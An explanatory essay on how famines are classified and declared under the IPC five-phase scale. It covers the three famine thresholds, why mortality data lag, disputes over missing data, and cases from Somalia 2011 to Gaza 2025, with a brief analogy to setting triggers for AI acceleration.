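# Declaring slow-onset crises: famine classification, the 2011 Somalia famine and triggers for AI acceleration

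## Famine, the five-phase scale and the problem of declaring a gradual crisis

Famine is a lack of food so extreme and widespread that people die in large numbers, from starvation or from diseases their weakened bodies cannot resist. Since 2004 governments and aid agencies have come to judge the severity of food shortages on a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and others. Famine is the highest of its five phases and is rarely found. The IPC (2024) counted four cases in the preceding fifteen years: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and again in 2020, and Sudan in 2024. NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) reported two more declarations in 2025, for Gaza and then for parts of Sudan. Somalia's declaration came after eleven months of warnings, and many people had died by then.

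Aid workers call famine a slow-onset crisis. OCHA (2011), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, defined a slow-onset emergency as one that emerges gradually, often from several events together, rather than from a single distinct event. *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), lists drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples of slow-onset disasters, and earthquakes, flash floods and chemical explosions as examples of sudden-onset ones.

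Within hours of an earthquake, a government knows that it has happened and roughly where, and any failure to act is obvious. A bank failure also forces a decision, because once the bank cannot pay its depositors, a regulator has to close it, sell it or rescue it. With drought, no single moment forces a decision. The aid organisation CARE points out in *Protracted emergencies vs rapid onset* that missing rain does not cause an emergency overnight but leads to poor harvests over time. Food prices rise a little each week. The legal scholar Kulamadayil (2024) observed in *Global Starvation Governance and International Law* that the beginning and end of a famine are rarely clear. Anyone who wants to respond at "the start" therefore has to choose a point as conditions gradually worsen and defend that choice. There will always be a case for waiting, because this week's figures are only slightly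 worse than last week's.

Like famine, AI acceleration may develop gradually. The term means a rise in the pace of AI progress, especially where AI does a growing share of AI research. Suppose the share of a laboratory's research tasks that AI systems complete without help rises from a tenth to a half, and then to nearly all, over two or three years. No single day's change would oblige a regulator, a company board or a government to meet, though a serious accident might. Someone would have to decide beforehand what level or rate of change counts, who measures it and what happens once it is reached. Famine analysts have had to answer those questions in practice. The comparison is only partial, because faster research, unlike hunger, is not a harm in itself.

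### From failed rains to deaths

Drought seldom produces a famine alone. The IPC names conflict, economic shocks and extreme weather as the common drivers, usually in combination. War drives people from farmland, pasture and fishing grounds and destroys food stocks, direct effects that the UN Security Council listed in *Resolution 2417* (2018). It also disrupts markets, which raises prices so that households can afford less. Sudan faced all of these pressures at once in late 2026. allAfrica (2026) reported that the IPC had warned in October of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan, where an El Niño drought affecting about half the country had come on top of war, mass displacement and a shortage of aid money.

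When a farming or herding family harvests less, it must buy more food just as prices rise. At first it cuts other spending, and then it starts selling what it owns. The IPC manual published in 2008 by FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses a threshold of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. In Phase 3 of the scale, people still reach that threshold, but only by stripping their assets. Survey results on what people eat can therefore look tolerable while the family is selling the animals and tools that next year's food depends on. Many neighbours are selling too, which lowers the price the animals fetch. By Phase 4, people can no longer reach the threshold, and the loss of assets is close to complete and, in the manual's description, irreversible.

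Once people have nothing left to sell, they eat less, and their bodies begin to use up fat and muscle. Analysts track this wasting mainly in young children, using global acute malnutrition (GAM), the share of children under five who are dangerously thin for their height or have nutritional swelling. Disease causes many of the deaths, because malnourished children are less able to survive infections, and infections spread as families leave home for crowded camps with little clean water. The 2008 manual puts water use at more than 15 litres per person per day in a food-secure area and under 4 in a famine. Large and prolonged gaps in food consumption are likely to bring high malnutrition and eventually more deaths, according to *What is the IPC?*, an explainer from FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning service.

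The order is only a tendency. FEWS NET notes that acute malnutrition can be high in places with no acute shortage of food, because it has other causes. This is one reason analysts look for several kinds of evidence pointing the same way. But deaths do come late in the sequence. Rainfall and prices are leading indicators, which change before the harm occurs, while the death rate is a lagging indicator, which records harm already done. A definition of famine that requires proof of deaths will be hard to dispute, but it will take longer to meet.

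### The IPC and its five phases

Officials in British India classified famines in the 1880s under the Indian Famine Codes. By the early 2000s there were too many classification systems, with Oxfam, the World Food Programme (WFP, the UN's food aid agency), FAO and others each using their own terms. The label given to a crisis affected which funds were available, how much money came and which organisation did what. FAO described two errors that a common scale should make easier to catch: exaggerating a crisis, which wastes resources and can undermine livelihoods, and missing one, which leads to deaths.

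Nicholas Haan originated the new scale in Somalia, where an FAO team, the Food Security Analysis Unit, began using it in February 2004. Somalia had no effective central government, and Kulamadayil argues that this shaped the tool. International relief normally starts with a request from the affected state. With no state able to ask, aid agencies needed another way to show donors that the need was real, and they could use measured evidence to do so. The FAO team wrote the first manual in 2006. A second version followed in 2012 and a third in 2019, and analysts now use version 3.1, released in 2021. The 2011 famine in Somalia was therefore classified under the 2008 edition of the first version.

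In 2019 the IPC partnership had 15 members, among them FAO, WFP, UNICEF, Oxfam, Save the Children and CARE, according to its *Technical Manual Version 3.0* (2019). Kulamadayil counted 19 in 2024, only three of them from the Global South. Working groups inside each country, with members from the government, UN agencies and aid organisations, examine the evidence and have to agree on a phase. The partners do not usually send in a team from outside. In the Lieber Institute's *Food Security Assessments and International Law* (2024), the WFP adviser Sarah Fuhrman describes the IPC's method as the most widely accepted of its kind.

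The current phases, as they apply to a household, are these:

| Phase | Name | Condition of the household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (Minimal for an area) | Meets its food and other essential needs without unusual or unsustainable measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Eats just adequately, but cannot afford some other essentials without strain |
| 3 | Crisis | Goes short of food, or barely avoids it by using up essential assets |
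| 4 | Emergency | Goes very short of food, or limits the shortage only by desperate measures and selling off what it owns |
| 5 | Catastrophe (Famine for an area) | Has an extreme lack of food after trying every means of coping |

Analysts classify an area by the most severe phase for which at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or a worse one. If a district has 15 percent of its people in Phase 5, 10 percent in Phase 4 and 30 percent in Phase 3, they classify it in Phase 4, because the share in Phase 5 is below 20 percent but the share in Phase 4 or worse is 25 percent.

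In FAO's *Q&A with Nicholas Haan, Global Manager of the IPC*, Haan compared the scale to a thermometer that also shows changes of state, such as ice turning to water and water to steam. The comparison conveys that each phase is supposed to call for a different kind of help, not just more of it. But it makes the boundaries seem more natural than they are. Experts chose the 20 percent threshold for Famine, and hunger at 19 percent is not different in kind. They also did not intend that threshold as the signal to begin relief. The scale has two levels of recognised crisis below Famine, and under the IPC's own guidance a population in Phase 4 already needs immediate relief.

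The IPC scale cannot avert famines by itself, although UN News (2024) credited it with largely averting climate-related famines in this century. Somalia had used the scale for seven years when drought and war brought famine there in 2011.

### Catastrophe and Famine

Phase 5 is called Catastrophe when it describes households and Famine when it describes an area. Households in Catastrophe have an extreme lack of food and face starvation. An area is in Famine when more than a fifth of its households are in Catastrophe, at least 30 percent of its young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two of every 10,000 people die each day.

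People can therefore starve in an area that is not in Famine, and a great many have. The example district above is mapped as Emergency even though 15 percent of its population is in Catastrophe. Gaza in 2024 was a real case on a large scale. According to Fuhrman's article for the Lieber Institute, the IPC estimated that 343,000 people there were in Catastrophe in May and early June, and it projected 495,000 for the following months. It did not classify any part of Gaza in Famine at that point, but it reported a high Risk of Famine, its term for an outcome that is plausible in the coming months but not the most likely.

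The distinction is technically useful, since a few destitute households do not amount to a regional collapse, but it can also mislead the public. A reader who hears that there is "no famine" may conclude that nobody is starving, when the finding may mean only that fewer than one in five are starving, or that deaths have not yet reached the set rate.

### Classification and declaration

Classifying a famine and publicly declaring one are separate steps taken by different people. Analysts classify a crisis by comparing evidence with the scale, and the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts, must confirm or reject any finding of Famine. The IPC insists that it does not declare famines and only supplies the analysis that governments and international agencies may use to declare them. According to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives*, the affected country's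 government and UN agencies typically make the announcement jointly. This gives a say to a government that may have reasons to avoid the word "famine".

People use "declare" more loosely than the official line does. In the FAO interview, from the time of the Horn of Africa crisis, Haan himself said it was up to the analysts to make "such a declaration". FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* also uses "declared" for a finding that current evidence meets the thresholds. It is still worth distinguishing classification from declaration because either can be delayed. Analysts may lack the data to classify, or officials may have a finding and hesitate to announce it.

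A famine declaration does not legally require anyone to act, so no fund has to open and no government has to send food. *When a Food Security Crisis Becomes a Famine* (2011), a UN news item from the day after the Somali announcement, states that the declaration placed no binding obligations on the UN or its member states and served to focus attention.

Some law applies to famine whether or not it has been declared. In Resolution 2417 the UN Security Council asked the Secretary-General to report swiftly whenever a risk of conflict-induced famine arises, well before any declaration, but it promised only to give the reports its "full attention". The laws of war forbid starving civilians as a method of fighting, and Kulamadayil stresses that the offence depends on the act and the intent, not the number of dead. Courts have still used the IPC's work as evidence. In 2024 the International Court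 of Justice cited an IPC finding that Famine was imminent in northern Gaza, which was a projection rather than a declaration. Fuhrman worries that such uses will give governments a motive to obstruct the analysts.

A declaration's force is therefore political, and it comes late. "By the time famine is declared, people are already dying," Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs food security analysis at WFP, told NPR. The IPC gives the same warning in its fact sheet. At a Security Council debate in August 2026, Carl Skau, WFP's acting head, called waiting for a declaration "a total failure of duty", Inter Press Service reported. Since a declaration creates no duties, governments do not need one to act and could respond to a Phase 3 or Phase 4 finding the day it appears.

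### The two warning bodies in Somalia

Two organisations did most of the monitoring of food crises in Somalia before 2011. One was the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's aid agency, set up in 1985 to warn of food crises in many countries. FEWS NET belongs to the IPC partnership and uses its scale, but can publish its own analysis without the other partners' agreement. Its maps show current conditions and projections for the next eight months.

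The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU) worked only on Somalia. It was the FAO team that had devised the IPC, now with a slightly longer name. FSNAU gathered data on hunger, malnutrition and deaths and passed them to the UN, the aid agencies and FEWS NET. In July 2011 FSNAU and FEWS NET together classified parts of southern Somalia in Famine, and OCHA declared the famine.

The agreement between FSNAU and FEWS NET was meaningful evidence, but weaker than two separate counts would have been. FEWS NET was working from figures that FSNAU had collected. Because both groups relied on much the same surveys, an error in those surveys could have misled both. The groups were also linked through USAID, which founded FEWS NET and was one of FSNAU's funders when FAO published the 2008 manual.

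## Setting the famine threshold: three criteria and what each measures

An area in Emergency moves to Famine when it meets three criteria, which cover hunger, malnutrition and deaths. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets them as follows:

| Criterion | Threshold for Famine | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food | A score of 5 or 6 on the Household Hunger Scale |
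| Acute malnutrition | At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished (GAM) | Weight for height, or nutritional swelling |
| Deaths | A crude death rate (CDR) of at least 2 per 10,000 people per day | A household survey that leaves out deaths from injury |

Analysts can sometimes replace the CDR with the death rate among children under five, for which the threshold is 4 deaths per 10,000 children per day. They can apply the criteria to any district, camp or group of households with at least 10,000 people. The IPC is inconsistent about an area exactly on a threshold, since its overview of the criteria uses "more than" signs and its detailed rules use "at least". Surveys are too imprecise for the difference to matter.

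### Measuring hunger

Analysts measure hunger mostly by surveying households. The preferred questionnaire, the Household Hunger Scale, covers extreme experiences in the past 30 days, such as going a whole day without eating. Households score from 0 to 6. A score of 4 indicates Phase 4, and 5 or 6 indicates Phase 5. If 200 of 1,000 surveyed households score 5 or 6, the area has reached the threshold on this measure.

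Most other food surveys cannot distinguish Emergency (Phase 4) from Famine (Phase 5). WFP's Food Consumption Score weights the foods a household ate in the past week by their nutritional value, but its lowest category, "poor", covers both phases. Counts of the food groups a household ate the day before have the same limit. Questions about desperate measures, such as selling land, lose their value in a long crisis, because a family that sold everything a year ago has no recent sale to report.

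Analysts also need local knowledge to interpret the scores. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44 percent of households had a poor Food Consumption Score, which on its own pointed to Emergency (Phase 4). But analysts knew that 13 percent had scored poorly even in a normal year, because people there rely heavily on cereals and vegetables. They also saw that fewer than 10 percent of households were using the most desperate coping strategies, and they settled on Phase 3.

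### Measuring malnutrition

Field workers measure malnutrition by weighing children and recording their height. A child counts as acutely malnourished if their weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for their height, or if they have nutritional swelling. In a healthy reference population, only about 2 percent of children fall below that cutoff, so a rate of 30 percent is extreme.

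Where a full survey is impossible, field workers can measure a child's upper arm with a tape. A circumference below 125 millimetres counts as acute malnutrition. The two methods often identify different children, and the IPC puts their usual agreement at around 40 to 50 percent. The tape generally identifies fewer children, so its threshold is lower, at 15 percent of children.

The 15 percent threshold for arm measurements is a weaker test than the 30 percent threshold it replaces, because it can indicate either Phase 4 or Phase 5. Under the manual, analysts can use arm measurements only for a less certain finding, which the IPC then called "Famine Likely" and now calls "Famine with reasonable evidence". They must also show how the two measures relate in that area and provide evidence on the immediate causes of malnutrition.

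Substituting arm measurements for weight and height became controversial in Gaza, where the IPC Famine Review Committee relied on them when it confirmed Famine in August 2025. The committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) used nine earlier surveys from the Middle East to defend the 15 percent threshold for arm circumference. The typical malnutrition rate in those surveys was 1.9 times as high by weight and height as by arm circumference. At that ratio, 15 percent by arm circumference corresponds to 28.5 percent by weight and height, close to the standard threshold. Nine surveys from elsewhere in the region are weak evidence for a conversion ratio, but the committee had not treated 15 percent as decisive. It had used the same threshold in five reviews over two years, and in four of them it did not find the most severe phase of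 malnutrition.

### Counting deaths

The crude death rate is a simple ratio:

CDR = deaths / (population × days) × 10,000

In a population of 100,000, a CDR of 2 means 20 deaths a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. If the normal rate is 0.6, 180 people would ordinarily die in that time. The other 420 are excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the crisis. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because normal death rates vary widely between countries.

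In famine analysis, the IPC excludes deaths from injury, such as shelling, but counts the death of a malnourished child from diarrhoea towards the threshold. Similarly, the IPC says analysts should not use a high malnutrition rate as evidence of a food crisis if a disease outbreak unrelated to food explains it.

Few places at risk of famine have complete death registers, so researchers usually estimate the CDR by survey. *Retrospective determination of whether famine existed in Niger, 2005* (Reza, Tomczyk and colleagues, 2008) describes one such survey. The team picked 26 village-level clusters in each of Niger's eight regions and sought interviews with 20 households per cluster. Interviewers asked who had lived in the household since Tabaski, a religious festival on 21 January 2005, and who had died since. They used a calendar of well-known local events to help date the deaths. From 4,003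 households, the researchers estimated a national CDR of 0.4.

Such surveys rest on small numbers of deaths. If interviewers ask about 3,000 people over 90 days and learn of 54 deaths, the CDR is 2. But chance alone could have made the count higher or lower, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. It would be wider still if the deaths were concentrated in a few villages. The IPC partly allows for this uncertainty. If the CDR is below 2 but its confidence interval includes 2, analysts may rely on an under-five death rate above 4 instead.

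### Why the death rate lags

Deaths rise late in a famine, and surveys detect the rise even later. *Rethinking current famine classification* (de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey) reports that rations in the German-occupied western Netherlands fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day in late 1944, three months before deaths began to rise.

The survey also adds a delay. Interviewers often ask about deaths in the past 90 days, so the result is the average death rate over that period. If the rate has been rising steadily, the average equals the rate at the midpoint, a month and a half before the survey. If the CDR rises by 0.2 each month, the survey figure will be 0.3 too low (1.5 months × 0.2). On the day the true rate reaches 2.0, a survey will give 1.7, which is still in the range for Emergency. A survey will give 2.0 only a month and a half later, when the true rate is already 2.3.

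The error grows with the length of the recall period and how fast the death rate is rising. Reza and colleagues used a recall period of roughly eight months, so at the same rate of increase their figure would have been about 0.8 too low. If the CDR rose by 1.0 a month, a 90-day survey would be 1.5 too low, and would give 2.0 only when the true rate was 3.5.

Many people can die during these delays. If the CDR in the same population of 100,000 starts at a normal 0.6 and rises by 0.2 a month, it takes seven months to reach 2.0, and by then there have been about 1,470 excess deaths. About 700 more follow before a 90-day survey could give a figure of 2.0. Fieldwork and analysis take further time. Interviewers in Niger spent four weeks in the field, and the IPC expects an analysis cycle to take one to three months, not counting planning.

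### The case for requiring all three

Like malnutrition, reported hunger and the death rate can be high for reasons other than famine. Families may exaggerate their hunger if they think aid depends on their answers, and an epidemic can raise the death rate in a place with enough food. When all three measures cross their thresholds in the same area, explanations other than famine become much less plausible.

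Niger in 2005 shows why several measures are useful. Journalists and aid organisations reported famine conditions, while others accused them of exaggerating. Reza and colleagues found that in five of the eight regions, more than a fifth of the people caring for young children had resorted to survival strategies, such as selling land or moving the whole household away. Malnutrition in four regions exceeded 15 percent, the World Health Organization's critical level. But the CDR did not exceed 0.7 in any region. The researchers concluded that most of the country had been in a food crisis and that some areas had approached famine. Someone who looked only at survival strategies might have called it a famine, while the death rates alone might have hidden how desperate families were. The low death rates may also partly reflect the relief effort, which was well under way by the time of the survey.

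Fixed criteria also let donors compare crises, which matters because there is never enough aid for all of them. In 1998, while famine developed in southern Sudan, donors sent a disproportionate share of their food aid to people affected by the war in Kosovo. FAO cited comparability and accountability as reasons for attaching thresholds to the phases. If each country defined famine for itself, aid might go to the governments or agencies that used the word most freely.

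The third argument is credibility. Our World in Data, a research publication, describes the IPC criteria as a more objective and less political benchmark for declaring famine. Governments accused of causing a famine will look for the weakest evidence, and missing data on deaths is an obvious target. In *Systematic distortions in 25 August IPC Gaza report* (2025), the Israeli foreign ministry objected that recorded death rates in Gaza were nowhere near the threshold. That December, the Famine Review Committee stood by its finding, but a solid mortality survey would have made the finding easier to defend.

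Requiring all three criteria reduces false alarms but misses more famines. Suppose each measure, used alone, would wrongly indicate famine in 10 percent of places without one and detect 80 percent of real famines. If errors were independent, all three would wrongly indicate famine together in 0.1 percent of places without one, but they would jointly detect about 51 percent of real famines (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real errors are not independent, because one survey team may collect all the data, so both effects are smaller in practice. The IPC softens the requirement by letting analysts infer the third criterion from wider evidence when two are clearly met.

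### The case against waiting for deaths

The main objection, made by de Zwarte and colleagues, is that the mortality criterion is usually the last to be met, so famine is declared only after avoidable deaths. A workshop reported in Field Exchange, a periodical on emergency nutrition, raised a related concern that definitions relying on malnutrition and mortality data depend on information that can be difficult to gather and may arrive late.

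De Zwarte and colleagues also object to using one death rate everywhere. Before the war that began in October 2023, Gaza's death rate was below 0.1 per 10,000 people per day, so non-injury deaths would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach 2. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough, which implies a normal rate of about 0.3. The IPC allows for such differences in Phase 4, since a death rate more than twice the normal rate can count towards that phase even if it is below 1, but it has no equivalent rule for Phase 5. A relative rule would be fairer to places with low normal death rates, but it would require a reliable figure for the normal rate and make countries harder to compare.

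Even the under-five threshold can miss a severe famine. In Dutch cities in March 1945, deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, to 0.5 per 10,000 a day. Among infants the rate was about 3.4, four times the pre-war level. Both rates were below the threshold of 4. In several other famines, the steepest proportional rise was among children aged five to fourteen, whom the under-five rate leaves out.

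A government that wants to avoid a finding of Famine can also keep survey teams out. The famine scholar Alex de Waal writes in the World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* that Ethiopia blocked further data collection in Tigray after the Famine Review Committee warned of likely famine in July 2021. The government then treated the lack of evidence as proof that there was no famine.

Missing data had a similar effect in North Gaza in the summer of 2025. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported in August that analysts put 40 percent of households there in Catastrophe, twice the famine threshold. The analysts still classified the area in Emergency, and they had too little evidence to classify malnutrition at all. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), an update to the Global Report on Food Crises, described conditions there as probably similar to or worse than those in neighbouring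 Gaza governorate, where the committee had confirmed Famine.

A prominent threshold may also lead a party to allow just enough relief to stay below it. The IPC Famine Review Committee described a repeated cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies drove up malnutrition, an IPC warning followed, more supplies came in, and malnutrition fell slightly. A few months later the restrictions returned. A party that wanted to avoid a finding of Famine without ending the hunger could act this way, though the committee did not claim that anyone was managing supplies with the threshold in mind.

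De Zwarte and colleagues propose using changes in birth outcomes as earlier signs of famine. Babies whose mothers went through the last three months of pregnancy during the Dutch famine weighed 300 grams less at birth than babies born before it. Birthweight responds within a single pregnancy, and hospitals may record it routinely. However, many women in rural Somalia or Sudan give birth at home, where nobody weighs the baby. The proposal also doesn't specify how large a fall in birthweight should count. Such changes would be more useful as an additional warning sign than as a replacement for the death rate.

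### Severity and magnitude

All three criteria are rates, so they measure how bad conditions are in an area but not how many people suffer them. In *Famine Intensity and Magnitude Scales*, Howe and Devereux (2004) proposed measuring intensity, which is how severe a crisis is in one place at one time, separately from magnitude, which is the total harm the crisis causes.

Their intensity scale runs from 0, for food security, to 5, for extreme famine. Famine conditions begin at level 3, and Reza and colleagues give the cut-offs for that level as a CDR of 1 and a malnutrition rate of 20 percent. The magnitude scale ranks famines by excess deaths, from minor to catastrophic. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* says that a famine with more than 100,000 deaths is a "great famine" on this scale.

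De Waal calls the Howe and Devereux proposal the prototype for the IPC, but the IPC requires twice the death rate to classify a famine. He estimates that most areas in Phase 4 would count as famines on the earlier scale. His estimate may be too high, because he puts that scale's malnutrition cut-off at 10 percent instead of 20. Still, the comparison shows that the number of areas classified as famines depends heavily on where experts set the threshold.

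A threshold based on rates can miss the larger disaster. Suppose a district of 50,000 people has a CDR of 2.5 and a region of 2 million has a CDR of 1.5, both with a normal rate of 0.6. Over 90 days, the district has 855 excess deaths and the region has 16,200. If the district also meets the hunger and malnutrition criteria, it is in Famine, while the region is in Emergency despite having almost 19 times as many excess deaths.

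South Sudan in 2017 came close to this example. De Waal cites estimates that 38,879 people died across the country during the four months of the officially recognised famine. Only 3,183, about 8 percent, died in the three counties that analysts had found to be in or near Famine. An estimated 38,279 more people died in the following four months. Some of these deaths may have been violent, since fighting accounted for about half of the excess deaths in the war as a whole. But even if half of the deaths outside the three counties were violent, hunger and disease would have killed several times as many people there as inside them.

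De Waal made a similar calculation for Gaza in early 2024, when between 1.3 and 1.5 million people were in Phase 4 or worse. He assumed that one in every 10,000 of them died each day from hunger or disease, which would mean about 14,700 deaths in 105 days with no finding of Famine. In Somalia in 2022, many people did die without a Famine classification.

Maxwell, Khalif and colleagues (2020) argue in *Determining famine* that analysts should report magnitude, duration and geographical spread alongside severity. Researchers can establish magnitude, the total number of excess deaths, only afterwards, so it cannot serve as the test for declaring a famine in progress. During a crisis, agencies can estimate it by multiplying the number of people in each phase by a plausible death rate, as de Waal did. The result is rough, but it would stop a small area in Famine from drawing all the attention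 away from a much larger population in Emergency.

### What Phases 3 and 4 already call for

Defenders of a strict threshold reply that relief should begin well before it is reached. The manual already calls for urgent action in Phase 3 to protect livelihoods and reduce food shortages, and in Phase 4 to save lives as well. WFP describes Phase 4 as "the final warning for action". De Waal, despite his criticisms, writes that the analysts themselves are the first to insist that the famine threshold is arbitrary and that the response is already failing when a crisis comes close to it.

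On this view, the strict definition does little harm, because the lower phases give the warning and Famine marks only the worst cases. The Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts* offers some support. It summarises a study of four cases in Somalia and South Sudan between 2011 and 2020, in which researchers identified three routes: a sudden collapse, a deterioration in steps, and a deterioration that stopped short of famine. They concluded that analysts can detect these routes before deaths surge.

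The defence is sound as an account of how the scale should work, but Phase 4 covers a very wide range of conditions. A district with a fifth of households in Emergency and none in Catastrophe has the same colour on the map as North Gaza did with 40 percent in Catastrophe. In a long crisis, an area can also stay in Phase 4 for months while its death rate rises from 1 to almost 2. Donors who watch only the phase will see no new reason to act until the area reaches Famine. To see the change earlier, they would have to follow the figures behind the phase, especially the share of households in Catastrophe, which can rise well before the death rate does.

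## Making the classification when data are missing or disputed

Applying the famine thresholds requires measurements of hunger, malnutrition and deaths. In a war, analysts often have to classify an area without one of those measurements, and the authorities who control the area may dispute the others. The IPC handles such cases through a review procedure and several types of finding, each requiring different evidence.

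### From working group to publication

The country working group makes the first assessment. These groups meet in private two to four times a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a Nature Food study by Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2025). Members compare household surveys with food prices, fighting, the state of markets and natural hazards, and agree on the phase that best fits all the evidence. The IPC calls this "convergence of evidence". Analysts need it because measures of hunger often disagree, so one survey can point to several phases. Surveys of what people eat would resolve some of the disagreement, but the Food Security Portal's *Right-Sizing Food Assistance* reports that they are slow and expensive, and that war and displacement often hinder them.

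If the working group finds that an area is in Famine, or will be in the coming months, the Famine Review Committee has to examine the evidence before anyone publishes the result. The IPC also allows a review when the group cannot agree about Famine, when the IPC's central office (the Global Support Unit) has concerns, or when a partner organisation requests one. These rules limit a government's influence within the group, because if its representatives refuse to agree to a finding, the deadlock is grounds for a review.

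A preparation team then checks the analysis and picks out the issues for the four-to-six-member committee. According to FEWS NET, the review usually takes two to three weeks. The committee sends its conclusions to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the national government. The working group can still adjust its analysis before both reports come out.

| Step | Who acts | What can block or delay it |
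|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Aid agencies, UN bodies, governments | Authorities or armed groups refuse access, or donors stop paying |
| First analysis | Country working group | A member withholds agreement, or the government pulls out |
| Starting a review | Working group, Global Support Unit or an IPC partner | None of them asks for one |
| Review | Famine Review Committee | The committee has too little evidence to classify the area |
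| Publication | Working group and IPC | The group reworks its analysis, or the government uses its advance notice to object |

A government can obstruct a famine classification most at the first step, by keeping survey teams from collecting data, as Ethiopia did in Tigray. Once the data exist, several organisations can continue the process without the government's consent.

The committee is independent of the country's analysts but less independent of the IPC. When it reviewed Gaza in August 2025, two IPC managers co-chaired it, and its members included Nicholas Haan, who created the scale.

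### The possible findings

A review can end in one of five findings, or in no classification at all.

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear and compelling evidence on hunger, malnutrition and deaths |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence that two of the three thresholds have been reached, and wider evidence that the third probably has |
| Famine projection | An analysis in which Famine is the most likely outcome in the coming months |
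| Risk of Famine | A realistic chance of Famine if conditions turn out worse than expected |
| Population in Phase 5 | Evidence that some households are in Catastrophe, although the area is not in Famine |

The first two findings describe the same severity and differ only in how sure the analysts are. Until 2022 the IPC called the less certain one "Famine Likely", which was easy to mistake for a forecast. Risk of Famine is not a classification, and the IPC does not allow analysts to give a population figure for it.

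Projections depend on assumptions about the months ahead, including how much aid will arrive. Analysts may count future aid only if agencies have planned it, donors have funded it and it is likely to reach the most vulnerable people. A projection may therefore prove wrong because donors responded to it with more aid. Hope Michelson, who co-wrote the Nature Food study, says of projections in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." The IPC Famine Review Committee argues that people should regard such a projection as effective, not inaccurate.

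The argument is reasonable, but it could excuse any failed projection. The IPC projected Famine in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Gaza in 2024, but none of those projections was followed by a finding of Famine in the period it covered. To tell a successful warning from a mistaken one, someone has to check whether more aid arrived than the analysts had assumed, or whether fighting eased more than they had assumed.

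### Areas classified in Famine since 2011

Most reviews do not end in a finding of Famine. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* lists 21 cases: Somalia in 2011 and 20 that the committee considered up to the end of 2024. Six of the 21 ended in a finding of Famine, four in a projection, seven in a Risk of Famine and four in a finding that some people were in Phase 5. With the two findings of 2025, the areas classified in Famine from 2011 to 2025 are as follows:

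| Date | Country or territory | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to February 2012 | Somalia | Parts of the south, including Balcad and Cadale districts, the Afgoye corridor and displaced people in Mogadishu |
| November 2016 | Nigeria | Part of the northeast, in a finding made after the event |
| February 2017 | South Sudan | Leer and Mayendit counties, Unity State |
| Late 2020 | South Sudan | Gumuruk, Pibor, Lekuangole and Verteth, all in Pibor county |
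| July 2024 | Sudan | Zamzam camp, North Darfur |
| December 2024 | Sudan | Zamzam, Abu Shouk and Al Salam camps in North Darfur, and the Western Nuba Mountains |
| August 2025 | Gaza | Gaza governorate |
| November 2025 | Sudan | El Fasher in North Darfur and Kadugli in South Kordofan |

The IPC leaves Nigeria out of its own count of famines, possibly because analysts in West Africa use a related system, the Cadre Harmonisé. In Pibor, Zamzam and Gaza, the committee had reasonable rather than solid evidence.

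Sudan remained at risk of Famine in 2026. In May, WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported that nearly 19.5 million people there, two in every five, were in Phase 3 or worse. In October, the IPC's *Sudan* (2026) alert reported a sharp increase in children admitted for severe malnutrition in North and South Darfur, including in several areas that analysts had found at risk of Famine in May. The IPC's *Somalia* (2026) update warned of a new Risk of Famine in Somalia, this time because El Niño was bringing floods.

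More food entered Gaza after the ceasefire of October 2025, and by December the IPC no longer classified any area there as in Famine. UNICEF Canada's *Food security and child nutrition crises persist in Gaza despite fragile gains* attributed the improvement to increased aid and commercial traffic. But 77 percent of the population was still in Phase 3 or worse that month, according to de Zwarte and colleagues.

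### Gaza, August 2025

The Gaza finding is the most disputed the IPC has made. A team from several agencies began its analysis on 30 July 2025 and asked for a review on 4 August because it could not agree on how to classify Gaza governorate (which includes Gaza City) or North Gaza. It was sure that Gaza governorate was at least in Emergency, but could not reach a conclusion about deaths. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published on 22 August, classified the governorate in Famine with reasonable evidence. This was the committee's fifth review of Gaza and the first to find Famine. The Food Security Cluster's *Famine confirmed in Gaza Strip* (2025) put more than half a million people across the territory in Catastrophe and another 1.07 million in Emergency.

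Israel demanded that the IPC withdraw the report (Jewish News, *Israel demands retraction of 'fraudulent' Gaza famine report*, 2025). The IPC answered its critics on 30 August. In September, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that coordinates the entry of aid, set out Israel's case in detail in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). The committee replied again in December and stood by its finding. The two sides disagreed about every criterion.

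The committee relied mainly on a telephone survey to assess hunger. In July, 36 percent of respondents in Gaza governorate reported hunger at the Phase 5 level, above the 20 percent threshold. More than a quarter of households said they had begged for food, and 15 percent said they had searched for it in rubbish. No food had entered the territory between 2 March and 19 May, and deliveries in the following months fell short of the 62,000 tonnes a month the population needed.

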